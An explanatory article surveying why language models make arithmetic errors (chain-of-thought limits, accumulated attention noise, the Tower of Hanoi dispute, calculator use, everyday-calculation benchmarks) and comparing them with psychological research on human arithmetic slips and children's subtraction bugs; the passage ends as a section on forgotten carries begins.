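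Reversing the digits does not always change what a network learns first. In *Shattered Compositionality* (January 2026), networks learned to multiply a 40-digit number by a single digit, with the answer written in one of four orders, two of them deliberately scrambled. In all four orders, the networks learned the digits from both ends towards the middle. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) finds, with five-digit numbers, that a network learns the digits of the answer semi-independently, each with its own learning curve. These networks seem to learn the columns more or less one at a time, whereas a pupil who has understood carrying can use it in every column.

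Several such adjustments together can be enough. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, cites a study that raised accuracy on products of two five-digit numbers from 0% to 99.9% by reversing the answers' digits, using deeper networks, progressing from short problems to long ones and balancing the examples better. The gain held only for numbers of the length used in training.

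Wei disputes the diagnosis of Bai and colleagues. He argues that the long-range dependency comes from how we write the problem down, not from multiplication itself. He laid out two binary numbers as a grid, with the product of one pair of digits in each cell. At each step, every cell passes its value to a diagonal neighbour, and the cells in the first column pass on their carries, so no cell needs information from far away. A network with only 321 weights learned this rule from numbers of two to six binary digits, then got every test right on numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits, or more than 1,200 decimal digits.

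The grid already contains all the products, and training supplied the correct next grid after every step, so the network had even more help with intermediate results than the one in Chicago. Wei gave the same grid and training to five other designs, including a transformer. All five learned the single step perfectly but failed on longer numbers, because small errors appeared when they had to repeat the step many times.

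## Do written-out steps or a calculator remove the errors?

Wei's transformer showed that a network can learn every step and still get the answer wrong, so writing out the steps may not be enough to remove the errors.

A model can fail at a calculation for three reasons. First, the network may be unable to compute the right answer in one forward pass with any weights. Second, suitable weights may exist but training may not find them, as happened with the middle digits of products in the small Chicago network. Third, the network may have learned the calculation but still make occasional errors, as models do near a carry.

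Written steps get around the limit on what a model can compute when it answers directly, and they often make learning easier. But each extra step is another chance to make an error. A calculator takes over the arithmetic, but the model still has to use it correctly.

### What a direct answer cannot express

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved that some arithmetic is out of reach for direct answers. The task is to work out an expression with brackets. To make every number a single token, they calculated modulo a prime number p, which means keeping only the remainder after division by p. With p = 7, one expression works out like this:

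((3 × 5) + 2) ÷ 4 = (1 + 2) ÷ 4 = 3 ÷ 4 = 6

In arithmetic modulo 7, 3 × 5 = 1, because 15 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. Similarly, 3 ÷ 4 = 6, because 4 × 6 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 3.

The theorem covers networks with a fixed number of layers. Their width (the length of the hidden state) may grow with the length n of the expression, but no faster than a polynomial such as n² or n¹⁰. For any number of layers and any such polynomial, there is some length at which no choice of weights lets the network evaluate every expression correctly in a direct answer.

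The proof assumes that the network stores its internal numbers with limited precision, as real computers do, and that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different. Circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve every problem in TC⁰, however long the input, but problems in NC¹ may need more layers as the input grows. Earlier work had shown that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do no more than a TC⁰ circuit, and Feng and colleagues showed that working out expressions is at least as hard as any problem in NC¹. They did not prove that the classes differ, but most experts believe they do.

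A chain of thought removes the obstacle. Feng and colleagues constructed a transformer that writes out the steps correctly with only five layers and a width that does not grow with the length of the expression. The model reads each token it writes as new input, so a long chain of thought works like a network with many more layers.

The theorem does not give the length at which a real model must fail, and it does not cover a single long sum or product. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) note in *Faith and Fate* that long multiplication is among the problems transformers can express if their weights are perfect. The close carry errors in ordinary addition therefore need another explanation.

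The proof also doesn't show whether training finds the right weights, so Feng and colleagues trained small networks on a million examples of each task. Networks with three layers learned to write out the steps almost perfectly. Networks with three to five layers that had to answer directly did much worse, especially on longer problems. A three-layer network trained to write out its steps on expressions with up to 15 operations still did well on expressions with 16 to 18.

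### Written steps beyond the practised length

Dziri and colleagues found much less carry-over to longer problems. When OpenAI's 2023 models multiplied two three-digit numbers, ChatGPT got 55% right and GPT-4 got 59%. Accuracy fell to almost zero on larger products.

They then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but did badly on larger ones. The same happened when the training examples included all the written steps. They also continued training far beyond the point where accuracy levelled off, at a cost of $50,000 for direct answers and $40,000 for written steps, but this did not help.

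Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns. The partial calculations needed for a test problem had appeared much more often in the training data when the model got the problem right than when it got it wrong. The answer also did not always come from the written steps. Among correct answers when multiplying a four-digit number by a two-digit number, 82.3% had at least one mistake in the working.

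Like LeCun, they argued that errors must pile up in long calculations, but their formula also allows for luck. If each of n steps fails independently with probability ε, and wrong intermediate results still combine into the right answer with probability at most c, then

P(wrong answer) > 1 − c − (1 − ε)ⁿ(1 − c)

If ε is 1% and c is close to zero, the answer is wrong about 63% of the time after 100 steps and more than 99% of the time after 500. This is consistent with the models' working, in which wrong intermediate values came more often from correct calculations on earlier wrong values than from new mistakes.

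This argument applies equally to a person with pencil and paper who slips at a constant rate and never checks. It shows that longer calculations need either fewer slips per step or some way to catch them, not that a model lacks the method.

In October 2023, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, argued that models like MathGLM generalize by similarity to their training examples and never arrive at an algorithm for multiplication, however much data they get (*“Math is hard” — if you are an LLM*, Marcus, 2023). MathGLM has two billion weights, and its developers trained it on 50 million arithmetic examples with written steps. It got 85% of five-digit multiplications right, compared with 5% for ChatGPT, but its accuracy fell steadily as the numbers grew.

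MathGLM's results fit that description. The wider claim has held up only in part. The Chicago network learned to multiply unseen four-digit numbers without writing out steps when it answered, but its researchers tested only that length. No language model in the studies described here multiplies numbers of every length without error, whereas a calculator makes no errors within its range. Still, the length at which models start to fail has increased a lot since 2023, which is hard to reconcile with Marcus's conclusion that language models on their own "remain stuck".

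### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported a more dramatic failure in models that write long hidden working. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, they tested the models on four puzzles whose size they could vary. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

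Shojaee and colleagues tried each puzzle size 25 times with each model and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. It began to fail at eight disks, which take 255 moves, and with a few more disks it solved almost none. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini and the DeepSeek models also fell to near zero at some size. The researchers called this a "complete accuracy collapse".

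Three further findings made the researchers doubt that the models could reason in a general way. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less hidden reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. Claude also sometimes made its first mistake earlier on a bigger puzzle, before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10.

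Critics replied that the tests measured something else. According to *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), several leading models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did very well on the 15-disk puzzle when asked for a short program that prints the moves. The full list has 32,767 moves, which would not fit into 64,000 tokens even at three tokens per move. This preliminary test suggests that the models knew the method but could not write out that many moves. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), some of the Apple study's puzzles had no solution, so no model could have passed them.

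Neither point explains the failures at eight disks, since that puzzle has a solution and its 255 moves fit easily in a model's output. In *A model of errors in transformers*, Suvrat Raju and Praneeth Netrapalli tested that range by asking for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle. They shuffled the disks' labels so that a model could not recite a memorized solution.

They also gave a rule for which disk to move at each step. When the move's number is written in binary, the position of the last 1, counting from the right, shows which disk to move. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary. Its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves.

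The models had nothing left to work out, yet their accuracy still fell steeply as the list of moves grew. Raju and Netrapalli concluded that small random errors caused the fall, rather than a failure of reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues had taken a very similar result as evidence that models cannot follow a procedure reliably. The two groups agree that these models break down on long, repetitive procedures but disagree about why accuracy falls so suddenly.

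### Errors as accumulated noise

Raju and Netrapalli trace the errors to attention. At each step of a long addition, the model needs only two digits and a carry, but attention also gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens. Each irrelevant token adds a small error, and the total error grows with the length of the problem. The model writes a wrong token when the total crosses a threshold.

When the error is below the threshold, writing a token removes it, because the model has to choose one digit, and if it chooses the right one, the next step starts from an exact value. Raju and Netrapalli think this is why models are so accurate on short tasks.

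To turn this into a formula, they suppose that the error can point in q directions. In each direction, its size is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σc, where c is the length of the problem. If τ is the threshold, the share of correct answers is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2), with r = qσ²/τ²

Γ is the gamma function and γ the incomplete gamma function. Together they give the probability that the total error stays below the threshold. The two parameters have a simple meaning:

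- r is the noise rate. The average squared error reaches the square of the threshold when c = 1/√r, so a smaller r means that the model can handle longer problems.
- q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one.

When q is 2, the formula shrinks to a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). The values that Raju and Netrapalli found for ordinary addition with Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 are close to q = 2 and r = 0.004. The table compares the formula at those values with a model that has the same chance of error at every digit, set to agree with the formula at ten digits:

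| Digits in each number | Accumulated noise | Same chance of error at every digit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 96% |
| 10 | 92% | 92% |
| 20 | 46% | 84% |
| 40 | 14% | 71% |

As noise accumulates, accuracy stays almost perfect for a while and then falls fast. The drop looks like a collapse, although the model's method has not changed.

The researchers tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, with hidden working switched on, using about 200,000 prompts. The eight tasks were reversing a list, a chain of small multiplications and additions, choosing numbers from a list, the Tower of Hanoi, multiplication and three forms of addition. Most prompts told the model not to use code, but those for ordinary and binary addition did not.

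The next table gives 1/√r for four of the tasks, calculated from the fitted values. At this length, the formula predicts an accuracy between about 55% and 75%.

| Task | Length measured in | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list | List items | 61 | 66 | 141 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Moves | 62 | 34 | 115 |
| Addition in prescribed steps | Digits | 24 | 32 | 21 |
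| Multiplying 7,869 by another number | Digits of the other number | 7 | 8 | 11 |

The formula fitted most of the results closely, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers chose r and q separately for every task and model, and a curve with two adjustable parameters can match many kinds of decline. They assumed that the noise grows in proportion to length, but a version in which errors partly cancel out, so that noise grows with the square root of length, fitted about equally well. They preferred the first version because its values of q were easier to interpret. Even so, q was only 0.56 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on addition in prescribed steps, which makes little sense as a number of directions.

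A change to the prompt gave more direct support. If attention strays to the wrong digits, labelling each digit with its place should help. Raju and Netrapalli told Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 34 as P0 = 4 and P1 = 3, multiply the labelled digits, add the products that belong to the same place, and only then carry. With this prompt, Flash did better on multiplication than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the ordinary prompt. Flash's noise rate fell from 0.022 to 0.0038, which raises the length in the last row of the table from 7 digits to 16. But the new prompt also spelled out more steps and told the model to check its conversions carefully, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

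The formula failed completely in one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. It describes models that repeat one procedure, and a strong model may not do that unless someone tells it to. This matters in practice because people normally don't tell a model which method to use.

### How far written steps now reach

Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, described his multiplication tests in AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (November 2024). GPT-4o struggled even with four-digit numbers, while the newer o1, which wrote long hidden working, struggled only beyond nine digits. Deng saw this as a failure to generalize, since a student who can multiply nine-digit numbers can easily multiply ten-digit ones. The noise account also predicts that accuracy falls with length, so the drop alone cannot show which explanation is right.

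In the tests described earlier, the 2026 models did well on nine-digit multiplication (sanand0) and on sums of up to 100 digits (Mohsenvand). Those tests used different problems and settings from Deng's, so comparing the results does not give an exact rate of progress.

Errors still appear in longer sums, such as the three that GPT-6.1 Sol got wrong in Mohsenvand's test. A model that gets every 100-digit sum right has clearly learned a good deal about addition, so its mistakes on longer sums look more like slips than a missing method, although accuracy figures are not enough to establish this.

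### What models can do without working

Direct answers have improved too, but much less. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tested models that had to answer at once in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025). One set of problems consisted of expressions with five to seven operations on whole numbers from −99 to 99, such as

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

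Here // means dividing and rounding down, and the answer is 2,034. Feng and colleagues' theorem concerns expressions of this kind, though of unlimited length. Greenblatt also tried stating the same problem ten times in the prompt before the model answered:

| Model | Problem stated once | Problem stated ten times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.3% |
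| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.0% | 54.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% |

Even the best model in the table got more than half of these problems wrong when each was given once. Writing out the steps makes a large difference. On a separate set of fairly easy competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right when it answered immediately and 90.6% with up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

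The gain from repeating the problem is surprising because the repeats contain no new information. Meaningless filler helped almost as much. Adding the numbers 1 to 300 after each competition problem raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%. The extra tokens probably help by giving the network more positions at which to compute before it has to answer. They allow more parallel computation but add no layers, so the theorem's limit still applies.

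Only models from 2024 onwards benefited from extra tokens, which fits Singh and Strouse's finding that extra tokens alone did not help GPT-3.5 add. Older models had the same extra tokens but did not benefit, so their weakness in direct answers probably came partly from what they had learned.

In a companion post, *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (2025), Greenblatt measured this ability by how long the problems would take a person. Without writing out steps, Opus 4.5 solved half of the problems that would take a strong high-school math competitor about 3.5 minutes, and that time horizon had been doubling roughly every nine months. The figure is rough because Claude estimated the human times.

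Direct answers can also be close to the truth and still impossible. The blog post *Does 1025 modulo 57 equal 59?* describes asking GPT-4.1 for the remainder when 1,025 is divided by 57, with the instruction to give only the number. The correct answer is 56, which is also the largest possible remainder when dividing by 57. The model gave 59 a probability of 53% and 58 a probability of 46%.

The author tried all 56 numbers from 970 to 1,025, and the model's top answer was usually within 3 of the right one. The model seems to have estimated roughly how large the remainder was without applying the rule that limits it. This resembles the pathway for estimating rough size that Ameisen and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but nobody has traced the calculation inside GPT-4.1.

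### Handing the sum to a calculator

A model with a calculator or a short program doesn't have to do the arithmetic itself, however long the numbers are. Marcus wrote in 2023 that some kind of hybrid might well work. The remaining errors come from how the model uses the tool. Bie and colleagues, for example, saw Gemini 2.5 Pro skip calls and miscopy results. Copying a long number is a repetitive task of the kind that Raju and Netrapalli studied, so the chance of a mistake probably grows with the number's length.

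A model can also send the calculator the wrong calculation. Bie and colleagues' task left little room for this because its questions already stated the calculation, which everyday questions usually don't.

### Calculations from everyday life

In *The ORCA Benchmark*, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues tested five chatbots on 500 everyday problems in October 2025. Most of the team worked for Omni Calculator, which publishes online calculators, and they marked each answer against the company's own calculators. They used the ordinary chat interfaces and do not state whether the models could run code.

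| Model | All problems | Mathematics and conversions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.0% | 83.0% |
| Grok 4 | 62.8% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.0% | 74.1% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 49.4% | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2% | 59.9% |

The researchers attributed 33.4% of the wrong answers to calculation errors and 34.7% to rounding or precision. The models got about 46% of the problems wrong on average, so roughly 15% of all answers contained a calculation error.

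Many of these errors were plausible. One question asked what $50,000 would grow to in 18 months at 5% a year, compounded weekly. The answer is $53,892.27. ChatGPT-5 gave $53,908.65 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave $53,906.50. Both were about 0.03% too high, an error few people would notice without redoing the calculation.

A calculator would have prevented these errors, but not all of the others. Wrong formulas, wrong assumptions and wrong inputs together made up 30% of the failures. In one problem, seven lights connected in parallel share a current of 5 milliamps, and the task is to find how much power the resistor uses. The answer is 42 milliwatts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the arithmetic correctly but took 5 milliamps as the current through each light, so it got 294 milliwatts, seven times the right answer.

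The marking also makes the models look worse at arithmetic than they are. An answer had to match the displayed result exactly after rounding, so a body mass index of 31.8 instead of 31.9 counted as wrong. In some problems, the expected answer depended on a convention that the question did not mention.

One question, for example, asked how much a person would have at retirement after saving $500 a month for 32 years at 7%, starting with $40,000. Herambourg and colleagues expected $1,009,919.76, which is right only if each year's deposits earn nothing until the year ends. Grok 4 answered $1,056,211.38. They attributed the difference to a slip in calculating growth on the first $40,000, but that slip accounts for only about $48 of the $46,000 difference.

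A more recent test also found low scores, but arithmetic had less to do with them. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports that Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers, asked 18 models 121 questions about money, five times each. The 17 models still in service got 43% right on average, and the best, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning switched on, got 61%. Randall does not mention whether the models could use tools.

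Saturn counted an answer as correct only if it included every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. The largest group of failures, 37.1%, were generally incomplete answers, while another 18.4% left out a required figure, limit or deadline and 6.1% involved invented rules. Accuracy was only 12% on the hardest questions, which combined several tax rules with precise figures. The models averaged 54% on the easiest questions, which needed no calculation, so a calculator could not have prevented most of those failures.

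## What arithmetic errors do people make?

Psychologists have studied people's arithmetic errors in detail, and the errors fall into three broad kinds. A person may misremember the answer to a simple problem such as 7 × 8. A pupil may use the same wrong procedure, called a bug, on one problem after another. Someone who knows the right procedure may also make a slip, failing to carry it out correctly on a particular occasion.

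The boundaries between types of error are not sharp. For example, VanLehn (1987), in *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning*, counts a wrong fact such as 7 − 3 = 5 as a slip. The evidence on bugs comes mostly from children who were still learning to subtract, while the evidence on memory and carrying comes mostly from non-specialist adults who had known arithmetic for years.

### Wrong answers from memory

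Adults answer most single-digit multiplication problems by recalling the answer. If you ignore the order of the two numbers and leave out 0 and 1, which follow simple rules, there are only 36 facts to remember. Yet in *Reducing Interference Improves the Memorization of Multiplication Facts* (Dotan and Friedmann, 2019), a comparison group of 12 adults aged about 40 averaged 2.5 errors on the 36 facts, or about 7%. Extremely slow correct answers also counted as errors.

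The wrong answers have a pattern. Christianson and Becker, in *A Model for Associative Multiplication*, give figures from a 1996 study by Girelli and colleagues, who sorted normal adults' errors into five types:

| Type of error | Example for 4 × 7 = 28 | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Operand error: correct if one of the two numbers were different | 21 (3 × 7) | 66.4% |
| Close miss: within 10% of the right answer | 29 | 20.0% |
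| Not in the times table | 17 | 6.7% |
| In the times table, but for two other numbers | 25 (5 × 5) | 3.9% |
| Correct for another operation | 11 (4 + 7) | 3.0% |

About 70% of the wrong answers were therefore correct answers to some other multiplication problem, usually a neighbouring one.

In 1985, the psychologists Campbell and Graham proposed the network interference model to explain such errors. In their account, memory stores arithmetic facts as a web of associations. The problem 6 × 7 is linked to 42, but also more weakly to 48, because 6 × 8 = 48 shares the 6. When a person sees 6 × 7, both answers come to mind to some degree, and the person occasionally gives the wrong one. The multiplication table is hard to learn for the same reason, since its facts use only ten digits and closely resemble each other.

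In 1987, Campbell gave people a fixed set of arithmetic problems, either alone or mixed with related ones. People answered the same problems more slowly and made more errors when the related problems were included.

Dotan and Friedmann tested the effect of similarity between facts on DL, a woman of 40 who had struggled with the times table since primary school. She got 14 of the 36 facts wrong, although she made no errors in a short test of addition and subtraction. They taught her 16 facts by telephone, four a week, in 12 short sessions. In some weeks the four facts were similar and in others they were not. DL learned the dissimilar facts quickly and the similar ones poorly, and the difference was still there two months later. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers controlled which facts she practised together. But it comes from one person, whom they chose because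 similar items confused her unusually badly.

In the same paper, Dotan and Friedmann accidentally illustrate such an error by giving "9 × 9 = 63" as an example of a multiplication fact. The right answer is 81, and 63 is 9 × 7.

Some wrong answers also repeat a digit that the person has just read. In 9 × 6 = 36, the 6 from the question is also the last digit of the answer. Since 36 is the correct answer to 6 × 6 and 4 × 9, reading and memory both favour this error. In 4 × 8 = 48, the person has in effect read out the two numbers as one. Chinese-speaking adults make these errors more often than speakers of English, French or Dutch, which suggests that how a language words numbers can affect the answer. The difference also counts against the idea that people read a problem, find the answer and say it in three separate steps.

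### Why 8 × 7 is harder than 3 × 2

People are slower and less accurate on problems with larger numbers. Psychologists call this the problem-size effect, and it occurs in both addition and multiplication.

Geary, Widaman and Little (1986), in *Cognitive addition and multiplication*, measured it with 100 undergraduates. Each student saw 320 problems with an answer already filled in, half of them correct, and pressed a button for "true" or "false". They judged 4.9% of them wrongly, with a range from 3.2% to 8.5% across the four sets of problems. For sums of two single digits, the researchers fitted this formula to the time the students took:

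time in milliseconds = 888 + 9.87 × (product of the two digits) + 156 if the answer shown is wrong

For a correct 3 + 4 = 7, this gives about 1.0 seconds, and for 8 + 9 = 17 about 1.6 seconds. The time to check a sum therefore depends on the product of its digits. If adults counted up from the larger number, as young children do, the time should depend on the smaller number instead, but that version fitted somewhat less well, explaining 68% of the variation against 74%. Geary and colleagues interpreted their result as evidence that adults look up sums in a memory network where larger sums take longer to reach. The difference in fit is small, so the timing alone is modest evidence against counting.

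Campbell and Graham suggested that arithmetic facts with larger numbers are harder to recall because people meet small numbers more often. As with language models, it is hard to separate how common a problem is from how difficult it is. Christianson and Becker note that a 1986 study by Hamann and Ashcraft found some evidence against the frequency explanation.

Christianson and Becker looked for the cause in how people represent quantities. They built a small neural network that received each digit as a rough magnitude, with more overlap between 8 and 9 than between 2 and 3. The network converted each magnitude into an exact digit, looked up the product in a learned table, and turned the result into digits in the same two-stage way. Random noise in the rough magnitudes could change one digit into another.

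After 400 rounds of training, the network made 85 errors in 320 trials (27%), several times the adult error rate. Of these errors, 65.9% were operand errors and 20.0% were close misses, almost exactly the human shares. The network also made more errors on larger problems. Christianson and Becker singled out 400 rounds because that amount of training matched the human figures best. They did not know which part of the design produced the mix of errors, although the mix changed little with less or more training.

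### Exact facts and rough quantities

The idea that people have both a rough sense of quantity and a store of exact facts comes partly from patients with brain damage. In 1982 the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington described DRC, a man who had had a stroke. His intelligence was normal and he understood what the arithmetic operations meant. He could quickly estimate an answer, but to find the exact one he had to count or use another step-by-step method.

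In 1999, Stanislas Dehaene, Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues argued that people store exact arithmetic facts in words, much as they store a rhyme, and estimate with a separate sense of quantity that does not depend on language. This sense may have evolved long ago, since humans, monkeys and pigeons show similar patterns when they judge how many objects they see.

Dotan and Friedmann review the evidence for the verbal half of the theory. Patients who lose their multiplication facts tend to have language problems too, whereas patients who can no longer subtract tend to have trouble with quantities. In brain scans, multiplication activates regions also used for language and remembering words. If people store the times table as sentences, the interference between "six times seven" and "six times eight" is an example of the confusion between similar words that occurs in many kinds of memory tasks.

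The division is probably less clean than this. McCrink and Spelke reported in 2010 that people can do a kind of multiplication without words, although Dotan and Friedmann write that most researchers still regard multiplication as mainly verbal. Geary and colleagues found that response times rose with problem size at about the same rate in addition and multiplication, and concluded that one memory network holds both sets of facts. But DL could add and subtract despite having lost much of her multiplication table, which is easier to explain if the two sets are at least partly separate. Still, answers such as 4 × 7 = 11 show that people sometimes mix up the two operations.

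### Pupils who follow the wrong procedure

Children also get problems wrong even when they know the individual arithmetic facts involved. In the 1970s, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton led a group at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman that argued teachers often mistook these errors for carelessness. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a student whose answers included 328 + 917 = 1,345 and 989 + 52 = 1,141, both 100 too high.

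The student added the columns from the right, as taught, but never reset the carry after using it. In 328 + 917, the units give 15, so he wrote 5 and carried 1. He correctly added that 1 in the tens to get 4, but then added it again in the hundreds and got 13 instead of 12. In 989 + 52, he added the carries from both the units and the tens in the hundreds. Brown and colleagues suggest that a sensible child might make this error by keeping track of the carry on his fingers and forgetting to fold them back down.

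Another boy seemed to give random answers for much of a school year. One word problem required him to add 2,975 and 1,828, and he wrote 3,191 instead of 4,803. His teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well as arithmetic. In fact he had chosen the right operation and made the same mistake he made everywhere else. Whenever a column added up to 10 or more, he wrote down the 1 he should have carried and forgot the other digit:

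| Column | Digits | Sum | What he wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 5 + 8 | 13 | 1 |
| Tens | 7 + 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Hundreds | 9 + 8 | 17 | 1 |
| Thousands | 2 + 1 | 3 | 3 |

Brown and colleagues concluded that students follow procedures remarkably well, but often the wrong ones.

Subtraction turned out to be the best place to study this, because borrowing is difficult and children get it wrong in many ways. In 1978 Brown and Burton reported an analysis of tests by about 1,300 students. Their definition of a bug is strict. A student has a particular bug only if the wrong procedure reproduces the student's answers to a whole test, digit for digit, so a chance match is very unlikely. These four bugs all give wrong answers to 207 − 128 = 79:

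| Bug | What the pupil does | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller-from-larger | Takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column | 121 |
| Zero-instead-of-borrow | Writes 0 wherever the top digit is too small | 100 |
| Borrow-no-decrement | Adds 10 to a column without taking 1 from the next | 189 |
| Borrow-from-zero | Changes a 0 to 9 when borrowing, but takes nothing from the digit beyond it | 179 |

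Some bugs produce impossible answers. The psychologist Ohlsson (2015), in *Constraint-Based Modeling*, recalls teachers' frustration at 324 − 65 = 341. The pupil has subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column and got an answer larger than the starting number. Borrowing without taking anything from the next column gives 369, which is also too large. Ohlsson adds that some children could judge correctly whether another person had done a calculation properly but still made errors when they did it themselves.

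### Impasses and repairs

Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, tried to explain why children have these bugs and not others by deriving them from a few principles. They wrote out the correct procedure for subtraction as 12 rules and deleted one to represent something a pupil had never learned or had forgotten. A pupil who follows the remaining rules often reaches an impasse, a step they cannot carry out. Instead of stopping, as a computer program would, the pupil finds some way past it. Brown and VanLehn call this a repair.

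Suppose a pupil lacks the rule that says to borrow when the top digit is too small. In the units column of 207 − 128, he has to take 8 from 7, which he knows he cannot do. Among the possible repairs are:

- He swaps the two digits and takes 7 from 8, which produces the smaller-from-larger bug.
- He goes back to counting objects. If he has seven apples and someone takes eight, he has none left, so he writes 0.
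- He gives up on the problem and moves to the next one.
- He skips the column and leaves a blank.

The theory treats gaps and repairs as independent, so every repair should occur with every impasse it can apply to. This makes the theory hard to adjust to fit an awkward case, because any new repair that explains one known bug also predicts many other wrong procedures, and researchers can check whether children use them.

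The theory also had to avoid predicting errors that nobody makes. Brown and VanLehn call these star-bugs, after the asterisk that linguists put before an unacceptable sentence. For example, an imaginary pupil changes a 0 to 9 when borrowing from it but never takes 1 from any other digit, and so gets 3,075 − 1,298 = 2,787. Experts agreed that no child would do this, because a pupil who has learned the special case of borrowing from zero must have learned ordinary borrowing first. Brown and VanLehn therefore did not allow a general rule to disappear while its special case remained. They also assumed that pupils reject some repairs on sight, such as one that leaves a gap in the middle of an answer. That assumption excluded a star-bug, but also a bug that real pupils have.

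The final version of the theory generated 33 procedures. Of these, 21 were known bugs, one was correct, one was a star-bug, and ten had not yet been observed. At the first test in September 1979, only 16 of the 33 were known bugs. The number rose to 21 by December because some of the predicted errors had turned up in pupils' work. This was a success, since a theory fitted only to old data would not be expected to predict new errors. But the list of observed bugs had reached 89, so the theory accounted for less than a quarter of them, which Brown and VanLehn described as a rather severe problem.

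### What textbooks leave out

Deleting rules from a correct procedure does little to explain how a child came to have a gap. VanLehn (1985) argued in *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples* that children learn arithmetic mostly by generalizing from worked examples, not by understanding the teacher's explanation. If the examples all happen to share a feature, a child may take it for part of the method.

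His best example is a bug called always-borrow-left. For 365 − 109 = 256, a pupil with this bug borrows from the 3 instead of the 6 and gets 166. The pupils in his sample had used textbooks that introduced borrowing only with two-digit problems, such as 65 − 19. In those problems, the column to borrow from is both the next one to the left and the leftmost one, so both descriptions fit every example the child has seen.

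A pupil who meets a three-digit problem at this stage reaches an impasse, because no column is both the leftmost and the next one over. VanLehn predicted three repairs. The pupil can borrow from the leftmost column, borrow from the next column (which is correct), or skip the step. He found one pupil who used all three in a single test, first skipping the step, then borrowing correctly, then borrowing from the leftmost column. The pupil also made ordinary slips on four of the problems. Of the 375 students with bugs in VanLehn's sample, six had the always-borrow-left bug, which Buswell had already described in 1926.

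Young and O'Shea (1981) offered a simpler rival account in *Errors in Children's Subtraction*. They also wrote subtraction as a set of rules, and produced wrong procedures by leaving out a rule or adding one from another arithmetic task. They tested the model on more than 1,500 subtractions by ten-year-olds. It accounted for about two-thirds of the errors, excluding those where a child had misremembered a number fact. Brown and VanLehn objected that some such edit can produce almost any bug, so the real explanation is the reason for the edit. Young and O'Shea suggested, for example, that a pupil who always borrows may have practised only on problems that needed borrowing.

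### How consistent are the bugs?

Many children's subtraction errors showed no pattern that diagnostic programs could find. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reports that these programs, including those based on the work of Brown and Burton and of Young and O'Shea, failed to diagnose about half of the children analysed.

The other half did not necessarily answer at random. Some may have switched between repairs, as VanLehn's pupil did, and others may have combined a bug with so many slips that no single procedure matched their answers. VanLehn also found that bugs could disappear or turn into others within days, often without any teaching. Repair Theory can explain a change between two bugs if both are repairs to the same impasse, but a program that looks for one fixed procedure will miss the change.

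Ohlsson notes that later studies found that lists of bugs from one group of students do not always carry over to another, and that bugs are often unstable. In 2002 Ben-Zeev and Ronald found that whether a bug looks stable depends on how abstractly it is described, since a child may keep the same general misconception while its details change. Stable wrong procedures certainly exist, because nobody gives 341 for 324 − 65, and a dozen other answers that fit the same procedure, by accident. It is much less certain what share of children's errors they cause, and that share depends on the pupils and on how a bug is defined.

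These findings concern learners. The American schools VanLehn describes start teaching written subtraction at about age seven and spread about ten lessons over three years, so many of the children he tested had not yet reached borrowing from zero. An adult who learned the whole procedure long ago has no such gaps to repair.

### The forgotten carry

Adults who know the procedure still make slips. VanLehn writes that psychologists commonly attribute them to noise in the way the mind handles information, which doesn't explain much. Studies of carrying are more specific.

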